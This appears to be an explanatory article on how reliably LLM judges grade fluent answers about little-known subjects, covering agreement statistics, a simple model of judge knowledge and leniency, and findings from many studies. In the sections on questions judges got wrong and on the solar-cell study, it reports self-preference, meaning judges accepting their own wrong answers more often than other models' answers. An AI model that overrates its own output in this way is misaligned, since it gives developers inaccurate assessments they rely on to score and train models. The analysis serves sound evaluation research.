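# How LLM judges grade fluent claims about little-known subjects

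## What does an LLM judge do, and what is the long tail of knowledge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare answers, usually written by another model. The practice spread in 2023. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work badly when a question has many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers now use judges to score models and to produce feedback for training new ones.

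The long tail of knowledge is the large number of facts, people, fields and languages that each appear only rarely in the text models train on. Judging claims about them is harder, because a judge that knows little about a subject may have only the wording of an answer to go on.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot about Anders Tollqvist, a minor figure in Swedish railway history. The chatbot replies that Tollqvist was born in Växjö in 1841, studied engineering at Chalmers in Gothenburg and designed the lattice bridge at Hällby, which opened in 1879. The answer is fluent and specific but wrong, because Tollqvist was a surveyor with no engineering degree and someone else designed the bridge.

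### What the judge receives

A typical judge prompt, printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), contains only an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, followed by the question and the response. The response is called the candidate answer. To check its accuracy, the judge has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from training without looking anything up. If the training text held nothing about Tollqvist, the judge can still confirm that a man born in 1841 could have designed a bridge by 1879 and that Chalmers existed when he was young. The false answer passes both checks. They show that its claims are plausible but don't provide support, meaning evidence that makes a claim true or checkable.

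A person with a search engine can check these claims much better than an LLM judge without search. Ten minutes of searching might turn up an obituary in a digitised county newspaper, or a museum page that names the bridge's real designer. If the search finds no source, the person can mark the claim as unsupported. That judge cannot tell whether nobody recorded the claim or its training missed it.

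Real models produce answers like the one about Tollqvist. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models for everything they knew about the Donald L. Conner House, an obscure American building. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect and put the house in Norman, Oklahoma. The judge in that study caught both errors because the researchers had given it passages from Wikipedia and the web that contradicted them. The researchers also asked about 100 entities that do not exist. GPT-5.4 supplied 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 supplied 1,944 about 43.

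LLM judges work in several formats. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one candidate a score or a verdict of right or wrong. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two candidates or declares a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers both with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), in which a judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which can be a set of scores, a ranking or a selection. The formula leaves out the rest of the prompt, which matters a good deal for obscure subjects. Some prompts include a reference answer for the judge to treat as correct. Grading without a reference answer or a source is called reference-free. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each with the candidates in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

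The format also limits what a verdict can show. If two chatbots both invent a career for Tollqvist, a pairwise judge can only declare a tie or prefer one invention to the other. Its verdict may be a sensible comparison, but it doesn't show whether either answer is true.

Developers use verdicts to score models and to train them. To score a model, a developer runs it on a set of questions and publishes the share of answers that the judge accepts. A verdict, score or preference that teaches a model which answers to produce is called a training label. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that pairwise verdicts can feed directly into direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer of each pair. Single scores matter more for reward modelling, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026). In reward modelling,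 developers train a separate model to predict scores or preferences, then use its output to steer another model's training. A wrong verdict on Tollqvist distorts one test result when used for scoring, but becomes part of what a model learns from when used for training.

### Counting a judge's errors

For a judge that gives right-or-wrong verdicts, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong. Human verdicts determine which answers count as correct for both rates.

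*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives the counts needed to calculate these for a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers. The table compares that judge with an invented one that makes the same number of mistakes in the opposite direction.

| Share of all answers (%) | Actual judge | Invented mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| Rejects a correct answer | 10.8 | 0.9 |
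| Accepts a wrong answer | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 27.1 | 17.2 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the humans gave the same verdict. For the actual judge, this is 61.2 + 27.1, or 88.3%. The humans marked 28.0% of the answers wrong. The judge accepted some of these, equal to 0.9% of all answers, so its false acceptance rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or 3%. Its false rejection rate, the share of answers marked right by the humans that it rejected, is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%, which makes it a strict judge.

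Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if two graders each graded at random in their usual proportions. The humans accepted 72.0% of answers and the judge 62.1%, so by chance both would accept an answer 44.7% of the time and both would reject it 10.6% of the time. That gives pₑ = 0.553 and κ = 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

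The lenient judge, the mirror image of the strict one, also agrees with the humans on 88.3% of answers, and its kappa is only slightly lower, at 0.67. These agreement figures make the two judges look nearly equal, but the lenient judge's false acceptance rate is 39%. The humans would give GPT-4o a score of 72, while the strict judge gives it 62 and the lenient judge gives it 82.

The difference grows when most answers are wrong, as they may well be on obscure subjects. If both judges keep their error rates but 80% of the answers are false, the strict judge's agreement with humans rises to 94% and the lenient judge's falls to 69%. High agreement on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on hard ones.

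Real judges differ in this way. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had several models grade nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B agreed with the human verdicts almost equally well, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on Scott's pi, an agreement measure similar to kappa. But GPT-4 Turbo gave seven of the nine models lower scores than the humans did, while Llama-3 70B gave all nine higher scores, by as much as 7.5 points. The researchers also estimated how often each judge marks an answer correct when its verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama-3 70B.

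Thakur and colleagues chose Scott's pi over kappa because the two treat leniency differently. Kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own rate of accepting answers, so it penalizes a judge less for accepting more answers than people do. Scott's pi assumes that both graders accept answers at the same rate. In the table above, the choice changes the result by less than 0.01, so kappa remains usable, but neither coefficient shows whether a judge's errors are too lenient or too strict.

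The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can also have opposite meanings in different papers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, a "positive" is a violation, so a false negative means the judge accepted a bad answer. In *Beyond Case Law*, the same error would be a false positive. Three of the four judges in *UDHRBench* erred mostly by accepting bad answers, while ChatGPT flagged compliant answers too often.

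Headline agreement figures also need careful reading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between human annotators on its own items, which gives a sense of what is attainable. It also rightly warns against relying on correlation, because a judge that scored every answer one point higher than the humans did would correlate perfectly with them and still be too generous every time.

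### Measuring obscurity

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of long-tail knowledge. The most direct measure for an entity (a person, place, work or organisation) would be how often it appears in a model's training text, but most developers do not publish that text, so researchers count something else.

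Wikipedia pageviews are a common substitute, as is the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) also collects incoming links, edits and page length, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines several such counts into one score.

Researchers must also decide where the tail begins. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, ranked entities by popularity and divided them into a head, torso and tail that each held a third of the total popularity. For titles in the film database IMDb, with popularity measured by votes, the head contained 767 titles and the tail about 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. A tail that large puts modestly successful films in the same group as films that almost nobody has seen. Giordano and Razniewski instead sorted entities by their number of Wikidata statements. Of these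 entities, 62% had fewer than 20 statements and 5% had 50 or more. But they included only entities with at least ten statements and a Wikipedia article of some length, which would have excluded Tollqvist and most of the people about whom a judge is likely to know nothing.

The measures also disagree with one another. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the published training text of the OLMo models. The ranking by pageviews matched the ranking by frequency fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones), but among the rarest entities the correlation fell to 0.10. Even the 0.76 is inflated, because the sample held only the most and least frequent entities of each type, which are easy to separate by almost any measure.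 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared pageviews, frequency in Wikipedia text and the number of linked facts for 35,868 entities, and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 among them. So pageviews can separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects appears more often in a model's training text.

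These counts all concern entities, but a subject can be rare in other ways. The Tollqvist question is difficult because a fact is missing. The question and answer are in ordinary language, and anyone who finds the obituary can settle the matter. In a specialist field, the grader needs to understand the material as well as have the facts. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt contained the relevant signs. In a low-resource language, one with little text or labelled data available for training, the fact itself may be famous. A judge may have learned when the Second World War ended and still misread a sentence about it in Amharic or Sepedi, partly because the software that cuts text into units for the model breaks words in such languages into many small fragments. A question can be rare in several of these ways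 at once, such as one about a rare disease asked in Sepedi, but an error rate measured for one kind of rarity cannot be applied to the others.

### Which humans?

An LLM judge over-credits an answer when it scores the answer higher than qualified human graders do, mainly by accepting wrong claims. Whether a judge has over-credited an answer therefore depends on who the graders were and what material they had.

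Crowd workers and volunteers often grade without tools. On Chatbot Arena, the public site that Zheng and colleagues described, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer, without having to check either one. A voter who has never heard of Tollqvist may agree with the judge only because both lack knowledge of the subject. A judge that scores an answer higher than such voters do isn't necessarily wrong, and it may have more knowledge of the subject than they do. When Giordano and Razniewski had a model rate Wikipedia subjects for informativeness and similar qualities, its ratings were almost a point higher than human ratings on a five-point scale. They suggested that the model probably had some knowledge of more of the subjects than an average person would.

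Annotators with a reference answer provide a firmer standard for facts. In *Beyond Case Law*, the two authors who checked the judge had the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 without special legal training. Compared with annotators like these, a judge is generous if it accepts answers that don't match the reference. What counts as a match depends partly on the annotators' instructions. Thakur and colleagues told their annotators to reject underspecified answers, such as "December" for "December 20", and GPT-4 Turbo caught only about a third of the answers with that fault. In *Beyond Case Law*, the humans accepted underspecified answers that were consistent with the facts, and the judge sometimes rejected them. The same judge, with the same verdicts, could therefore look lenient under the first rule and strict under the second.

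Domain experts, such as doctors grading medical answers, can catch errors that no reference answer mentions. But voters described as experts may not be specialists in what they grade. The "expert" votes on MT-Bench cover topics from roleplay to mathematics, and few voters can have been specialists in all of them. Specialists may also mark an answer down for an omission or for advice they consider outdated. When an LLM judge scores answers higher than specialists do, it may have missed false claims, or it may have graded true claims more leniently. Experts have to mark individual claims to show which happened, because an overall score combines both effects.

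## Can a judge grade an answer it could not have given?

Some answers are easier to check than to produce. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, because everything they need is in the grid. But the claim that Anders Tollqvist was born in Växjö in 1841 can't be checked from the sentence alone. A judge that doesn't know where or when he was born still has to return a verdict. Whether its verdicts tend to be generous depends on how often it lacks the relevant fact and how it grades claims when that happens.

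### A model with two numbers

Suppose a judge has the relevant fact with probability k and always grades correctly when it does. When it lacks the fact, it accepts a fluent answer with probability g, whether the answer is right or wrong. The value of g ranges from 0, for a judge that rejects every answer it cannot confirm, to 1, for a judge that accepts them all.

The judge can accept a wrong answer only when it lacks the fact, which happens with probability 1 − k, and it then accepts with probability g. The false acceptance rate is therefore (1 − k)g. The judge accepts a correct answer whenever it has the fact, and with probability g when it doesn't, so it accepts correct answers at a rate of k + (1 − k)g.

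Suppose g = 0.8. For a famous subject, k might be 0.9, so the judge accepts 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of wrong answers and 0.9 + 0.08 = 98% of correct ones. For an obscure subject, k might be 0.2, so it accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of wrong answers and 0.2 + 0.64 = 84% of correct ones. The judge is eight times as likely to accept a wrong answer on the obscure subject but only 14 percentage points less likely to accept a correct one, so a developer who tested it mostly on correct answers would see little wrong with it.

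Ignorance on its own predicts errors, but it doesn't predict their direction. With g = 0.2, the same ignorant judge is far too harsh:

| k | g | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Score awarded when half the answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8% | 98% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 64% | 84% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2% | 92% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16% | 36% | 26% |

The judge's overall score is too high whenever g is larger than p, the share of answers that are correct. The judge accepts pk + (1 − k)g of the whole set, and subtracting p leaves an error of (1 − k)(g − p). For a given gap between g and p, the error grows as the judge knows less.

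This matters for little-known subjects, where p probably falls along with k because the models that write the answers lack many of the same facts. Consider a judge with k = 0.2 and g = 0.3. If 80% of the answers are correct, it gives a score of 40% and looks severe. If only 10% are correct, it gives 26%, more than double the true figure, even though k and g are the same in both cases.

The formulas can also be solved for k and g. k is the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus its false acceptance rate, and g is the false acceptance rate divided by 1 − k. Published error rates can thus give rough estimates of both, and several appear below.

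These estimates rely on assumptions that don't always hold. A judge that knows a little about Swedish engineers will do somewhat better than chance on Tollqvist, so there is no sharp line between having a fact and lacking it. A false belief can also lead a judge to reject a correct answer. Knowledge doesn't guarantee a correct grade either. *RealMath-Eval*, which compared judges with experts on students' maths solutions, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. It's safer to read k as the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which depends only partly on knowledge.

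### Judges on questions they got wrong

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether an LLM should grade answers to a question it cannot answer itself without seeing a reference answer. They needed questions with settled answers, so they worked with experts in business and finance to write 160, at about an hour each, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written MT-Bench's reference answers for those 40, and 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because GPT-4 had dropped a minus sign. The researchers corrected these references by hand.

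Six models then answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The graders were mainly financial analysts, and they could see the correct reference answer. They marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of answers on which the graders reached no usable consensus, leaving 1,036.

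The human graders also had a warning in their guidelines that a model which doesn't know an answer will generally try to fool the grader with a confident wrong one. The LLM judges' prompt for reference-free judging had no such warning and asked only for an objective evaluation that identified any mistakes. In terms of the model above, the human graders' instructions would tend to lower g.

Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers could compare each judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly as a candidate with its grading on the rest. The sixth model, Gemma 2 2B, did not reliably produce verdicts in the required format. The table gives kappa between each judge and the human graders when the judge graded single answers without a reference. The researchers ran the test with an adapted MT-Bench prompt and again with one they wrote from scratch.

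| Judge | Adapted prompt: questions it got right | Adapted prompt: questions it got wrong | New prompt: questions it got right | New prompt: questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Under both prompts, every judge agreed less with the graders on questions it had got wrong than on questions it had got right. Phi-4's agreement on the questions it got wrong was barely above chance. The margins of error are wide (±0.14 for GPT-4o under the adapted prompt, on the questions it got wrong), and Yi's drop under that prompt is too small to be strong evidence. But the other four judges show large drops, which persisted when the prompt changed.

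Kappa does not show whether the extra errors came from accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, so the study's error rates matter too. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. The gap was particularly large when the judges had no reference answer, or only one they had written themselves. The researchers attribute this to self-preference, models' tendency to overrate their own output.

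Part of the gap may come from what GPT-4o knows rather than from self-preference. GPT-4o's wrong answers are all on questions it got wrong, so k is probably close to zero there and false acceptance should approach g. Weaker models' wrong answers include many on questions that GPT-4o can answer. On the finance questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and Gemma 2 2B 35% of the time, so GPT-4o must have been right on at least half of the questions that Gemma failed. Even without self-preference, GPT-4o would catch more of Gemma's errors than of its own. To isolate self-preference, a study would have to compare the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers only on questions that the judge got wrong.

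### Ignorance or difficulty?

The questions an LLM judge grades wrongly may be harder for anyone to grade. There is some evidence for this in law. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, found the largest gaps between LLM judges and human experts on answers where the experts also disagreed more with one another. It treats these as borderline legal judgments.

That explanation fits the finance and maths questions less well. The researchers had already removed the answers that people could not agree on. When GPT-4o received a correct reference answer, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.81, so it had graded those answers poorly because it lacked the correct ones, not because they were inherently hard to grade.

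However, the human graders had the answer key throughout. The study therefore shows how much less accurately a judge grades when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it can't show that people with equally little knowledge would do better. A financial analyst grading from memory might accept many of the same wrong answers, though presumably not if they had time to look things up.

Another difficulty is that kappa depends on how many of the answers are correct, even when the judge is equally good. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.62 if 60% of the answers are correct, but 0.36 if 15% are. Most of the other models probably also fail on the questions GPT-4o gets wrong, so most answers to those questions are wrong, and that alone would lower kappa.

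The single-answer results show signs of this effect. Yi's kappa under the adapted prompt was 0.38 over all the questions, but 0.23 on those Yi answered correctly and 0.18 on those it got wrong. Pooling the two groups raises kappa because correct answers are more common in the easier group, so a judge gains agreement just by accepting more answers there.

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of having different balances of correct and incorrect answers for easy and hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.28 on the others. Kappa also fell for Llama, Phi-4 and Yi, while Qwen's was low on both groups, at 0.12 and 0.16. GPT-4o's drop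 is smaller than in single-answer grading, which suggests that the balance of answers explains some but not all of the single-answer result.

A cleaner test keeps the questions fixed and changes only what the judge knows. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) did this with 500 pairs. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on correct and incorrect items, which is 0.5 for guessing and does not depend on how many items are correct. The judge scored 0.645 on its own and 0.852 when given the relevant knowledge.

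In the two-number model, balanced accuracy equals (1 + k)/2, so the two scores imply that k rose from 0.29 to 0.70. The items were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty cannot explain the change. This is good evidence that missing knowledge causes grading errors, but balanced accuracy cannot show whether those errors were generous, because it does not depend on g.

### What judges do with claims they cannot check

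The evidence on g is more mixed, although much of it points towards generosity. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested the argument in three languages. They first assessed what each judge knew about the task it was grading, then had the judges grade with and without a reference answer. They also varied where the reference appeared in the prompt.

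Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers as correct. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, but that maximum doesn't show the typical effect. For the question of generosity, it matters more that human graders who checked a subset of the answers generally agreed with the revised verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala therefore link the missing reference to errors in the direction of generosity, which the kappa results could not do.

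An earlier study of programming feedback, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), gives enough detail to estimate g. It collected 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had models write comments to help the students fix them. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid, and 14 models then judged the same comments. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge at exactly those two thresholds would have a k of 0.21 and a g of 0.95.

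School programming exercises are a well-known subject, and the judge can see the student's code, so a lack of facts is probably not the main problem. To reject a bad comment, the judge has to work out what the program does and what the student meant it to do. When it fails at that, it usually accepts the comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most sceptical of the 14, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but also rejected 16% of the valid ones, and its implied g is still 0.74.

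Such high values of g barely affect the overall scores, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. With k = 0.21, g = 0.95 and 92.5% valid comments, the formula (1 − k)(g − p) predicts a score about 2 points too high. If half the comments had been invalid, the same judge would have scored them about 36 points too high. Jain and colleagues similarly point out that a lenient judge's accuracy looks high when most of the output it grades is valid.

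Numerical ratings are also high when judges have no reference answer. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The judges rated each response separately, ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. On the ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8. Even the rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8 when rated by Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging.

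Ratings packed this closely produce many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the response GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. If a developer used such ratings to pass every response above 6, most rejected responses would pass, and the judge would behave as if g were high.

These ratings are weaker evidence about false claims than they may appear. A rejected response is only the less preferred of two, so it may contain no errors and deserve a 7. Some of the bunching also comes from using the single score that a judge prints. Girrbach and colleagues obtained finer distinctions from the same models by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A judge's probabilities may therefore contain some information about the difference between two responses that its printed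 ratings leave out.

Judges also differ a good deal in how strictly they grade. *LEXam* compared four judges on law exams and found GPT-4o the most generous, followed by DeepSeek-R1, with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro the strictest.

### A frontier judge in a specialist field

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model might know more and be more careful about what it doesn't know. Newer models have not solved the general problem of agreement. Norman and colleagues found the gap between raw agreement and kappa in every group of judges they tested, including the frontier models of April 2026. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) gives more evidence about the direction of any change. It tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells, an experimental type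 of solar cell.

The 755 questions ask for facts such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, or which papers report a cell above some threshold. A program computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Few of these answers can have appeared in any training text, because someone would have had to do the same calculation first. Qwen3-14B answered each question in six ways: once from memory, four times with passages retrieved from the scientific literature, and once with both the passages and the database. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

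Three judges then graded the answers. The table shows their results when they saw only the question and the answer, together with the values of k and g that those results imply.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Implied k | Implied g | Score awarded (true score 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 69.3% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 58.9% | 0.13 | 0.53 | 48.4% |
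| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 77.6% | 0.20 | 0.72 | 62.1% |

The two small judges closely resemble the ignorant, generous judge of the worked example. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, rejected 30.7% of correct answers and accepted only 11.1% of wrong ones, so it usually rejected answers when it could not tell whether they were correct. The overall score it gave was still slightly too high, because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by almost four to one. This is the case described earlier, in which a fairly low g still exceeds the share of correct answers.

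Qwen3-14B was both a candidate and a judge, which allows a rough repeat of the *No Free Labels* comparison. It answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly from memory. As a judge, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers it had written from memory, compared with 45.7% of wrong answers in general, and it ranked answering from memory as the best of the six methods. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of those same wrong answers, even though another model had written them, so self-preference cannot be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues did not have Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest judge, answer the questions, so there is no similar comparison for it.

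Claude Opus 5.5 was less cautious about answers that drew on the database. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones, compared with between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers that relied on retrieved passages alone. It scored the database method at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. These figures imply that it accepted about 84% of the correct database answers, which puts g at about 0.75 for this method, compared with 0.27 overall.

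Some of these wrong answers came from database queries that computed a mean where the question asked for a median, or counted tin–lead cells as lead-free. The result was still a precise figure from a real database, so a reader who saw only the answer had little reason to doubt it. The same judge also accepted 35.0% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper. A paper on solar cells may report efficiencies for many devices, including untreated ones made for comparison, so a wrong answer can be a figure that the paper does report, but for a different cell.

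No people graded these answers. Han and colleagues argue that none could have, since checking one median by hand might mean going through hundreds of papers. A solar-cell specialist without the database might well have accepted the same figures. The scoring rules were strict, with a tolerance of 1% for figures from a single paper. The results therefore show that LLM judges gave too much credit relative to the computed truth, but not how a specialist would have done.

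The results also show that a single value of g is too simple to describe a real judge. The same model wrote the database answers and the passage-based answers to the same questions, yet Claude Opus 5.5 was several times more likely to accept a wrong answer of one kind than of the other. A value of g measured on one kind of answer could therefore badly understate how many errors the same judge would accept in another.

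## Do judges over-credit claims about rarer entities?

The argument that LLM judges over-credit claims about rare entities combines two findings. Models recall less about rare entities than about common ones, and Krumdick and colleagues found, on finance and maths questions, that judges grade less accurately when they cannot recall the answer themselves. We would therefore expect a judge to make more errors on more obscure subjects. The evidence for each finding is fairly good, but it comes from separate tests of different models, and almost nobody has tested this prediction directly.

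### What models recall about rare entities

Early evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who asked models 18,171 questions, each about one attribute of an entity, such as a book's author. The questions were split equally among head, torso and tail entities, and models could answer "unsure". The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Model and entity group | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers |
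|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 answered questions about tail entities correctly less than half as often as questions about head entities. It also gave fewer wrong answers about tail entities, because it declined to answer most of those questions. But when either model attempted an answer, it was more likely to be wrong about a tail entity than about a head entity, and attempted answers are the ones a judge has to grade.

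These models date from 2023, but newer ones also often get obscure facts wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sorts factual questions into seven tiers of obscurity. In the most obscure tier, the median model answers about 8% correctly and frontier models about 22% to 28%. In the next most obscure tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without a reasoning step and 46.4% with one. A judge may therefore recall more if it reasons before giving a verdict.

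*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a similar pattern for news. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 258 events from 2021 to 2023. An answer counted as recognising the event if it gave at least one specific, true fact that the model could not have guessed from the question. For the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia views, 61% of answers passed this test and 12% were refusals. For the most-viewed tenth, 95% passed and 1% were refusals. The remaining answers, 27% for the least-viewed events and 4% for the most-viewed, failed the test but weren't refusals. A judge grading answers about obscure subjects would see many more of these.

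Popularity doesn't always make so much difference. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models to list all the facts they could about 600 entities, 200 from each of three popularity groups. GPT-5.4 produced 24.2% of the reference facts about the least popular group, 28.5% for the middle group and 38.7% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 26.4%, 27.7% and 36.2% for the same groups. Llama 4 Scout stayed between 5.9% and 8.1% and did worst on the middle group.

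The accuracy of GPT-5.4's statements also changed little with popularity. The reference texts supported 75.7% of its statements about the least popular entities and 79.2% of those about the most popular. When a model lists facts about a subject, it can leave out details it hasn't learned, but it has less room to do that when asked directly where Anders Tollqvist was born. The sample also included no one as obscure as Tollqvist.

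For very obscure subjects, it is hard to tell how many of a model's claims are wrong. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) collects encyclopedia articles that language models write from memory, branching out from a starting subject to related ones. In an audit of 20,092 claims, outside sources confirmed 94.0% of those near the starting subject but only 56.0% of those far from it. They contradicted less than 2% at any distance, and the rest could not be verified. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model isn't stating more falsehoods about distant subjects, only more facts that outside sources don't cover. That conclusion is too strong, because more than 40% of the distant claims have no evidence for or against them, and a large share of those could be false.

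### Recognising an answer without recalling it

A judge with poor recall of a subject may still grade claims about it well. Its prompt contains the candidate answer, and it may recognise a fact that it could not have produced unaided.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a reason to think judges might over-credit claims about rarer entities. It tested 13 models on facts from the most and least visited fifths of a set of Wikipedia pages, and separated the facts each model had stored from those it could also recall. For 10 of the 13, the gap between popular and rare facts was much larger in recall than in storage, so models often store a rare fact but fail to recall it.

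In an invented example, a judge has stored 90% of popular facts and 80% of rare ones, but can recall only 85% and 40%. As in the earlier model, g, the chance of accepting an answer without having the fact, is 0.8. If seeing the answer brings back every stored fact, k, the chance of having the fact, is 0.9 for popular facts and 0.8 for rare ones, so the judge accepts 8% of wrong answers about popular entities and 16% about rare ones. If seeing the answer doesn't help at all, k is 0.85 and 0.4, and the judge accepts 12% and 48%. Recall tests alone cannot show which case is more realistic.

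In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three small open models, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the correct answer, yet a classifier trained on its internal activity ranked that answer above every wrong one.

A prompted judge doesn't have this classifier, however. On average, the classifier measured 40% more knowledge than methods that use only a model's output probabilities, including asking the model whether an answer was true. So a judge may well recognise some facts that it cannot recall, but its verdicts probably don't use everything it has stored.

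Rarity could also change g. Current models can often tell when a name is unfamiliar, at least when asked directly. Li and Shi gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which they knew more about. In 684 pairs containing one invented entity and one the model knew, the models chose the invented one only once. If judges applied the same caution when grading, they might reject most claims about Tollqvist, true or false. But judges are typically asked only whether an answer is accurate, not whether they have heard of the subject.

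### The missing breakdown

A direct test would compare a judge's verdicts with human labels and sort the disagreements by how rare the entity is. No published study appears to have done this for reference-free judges, although several have some of the necessary data.

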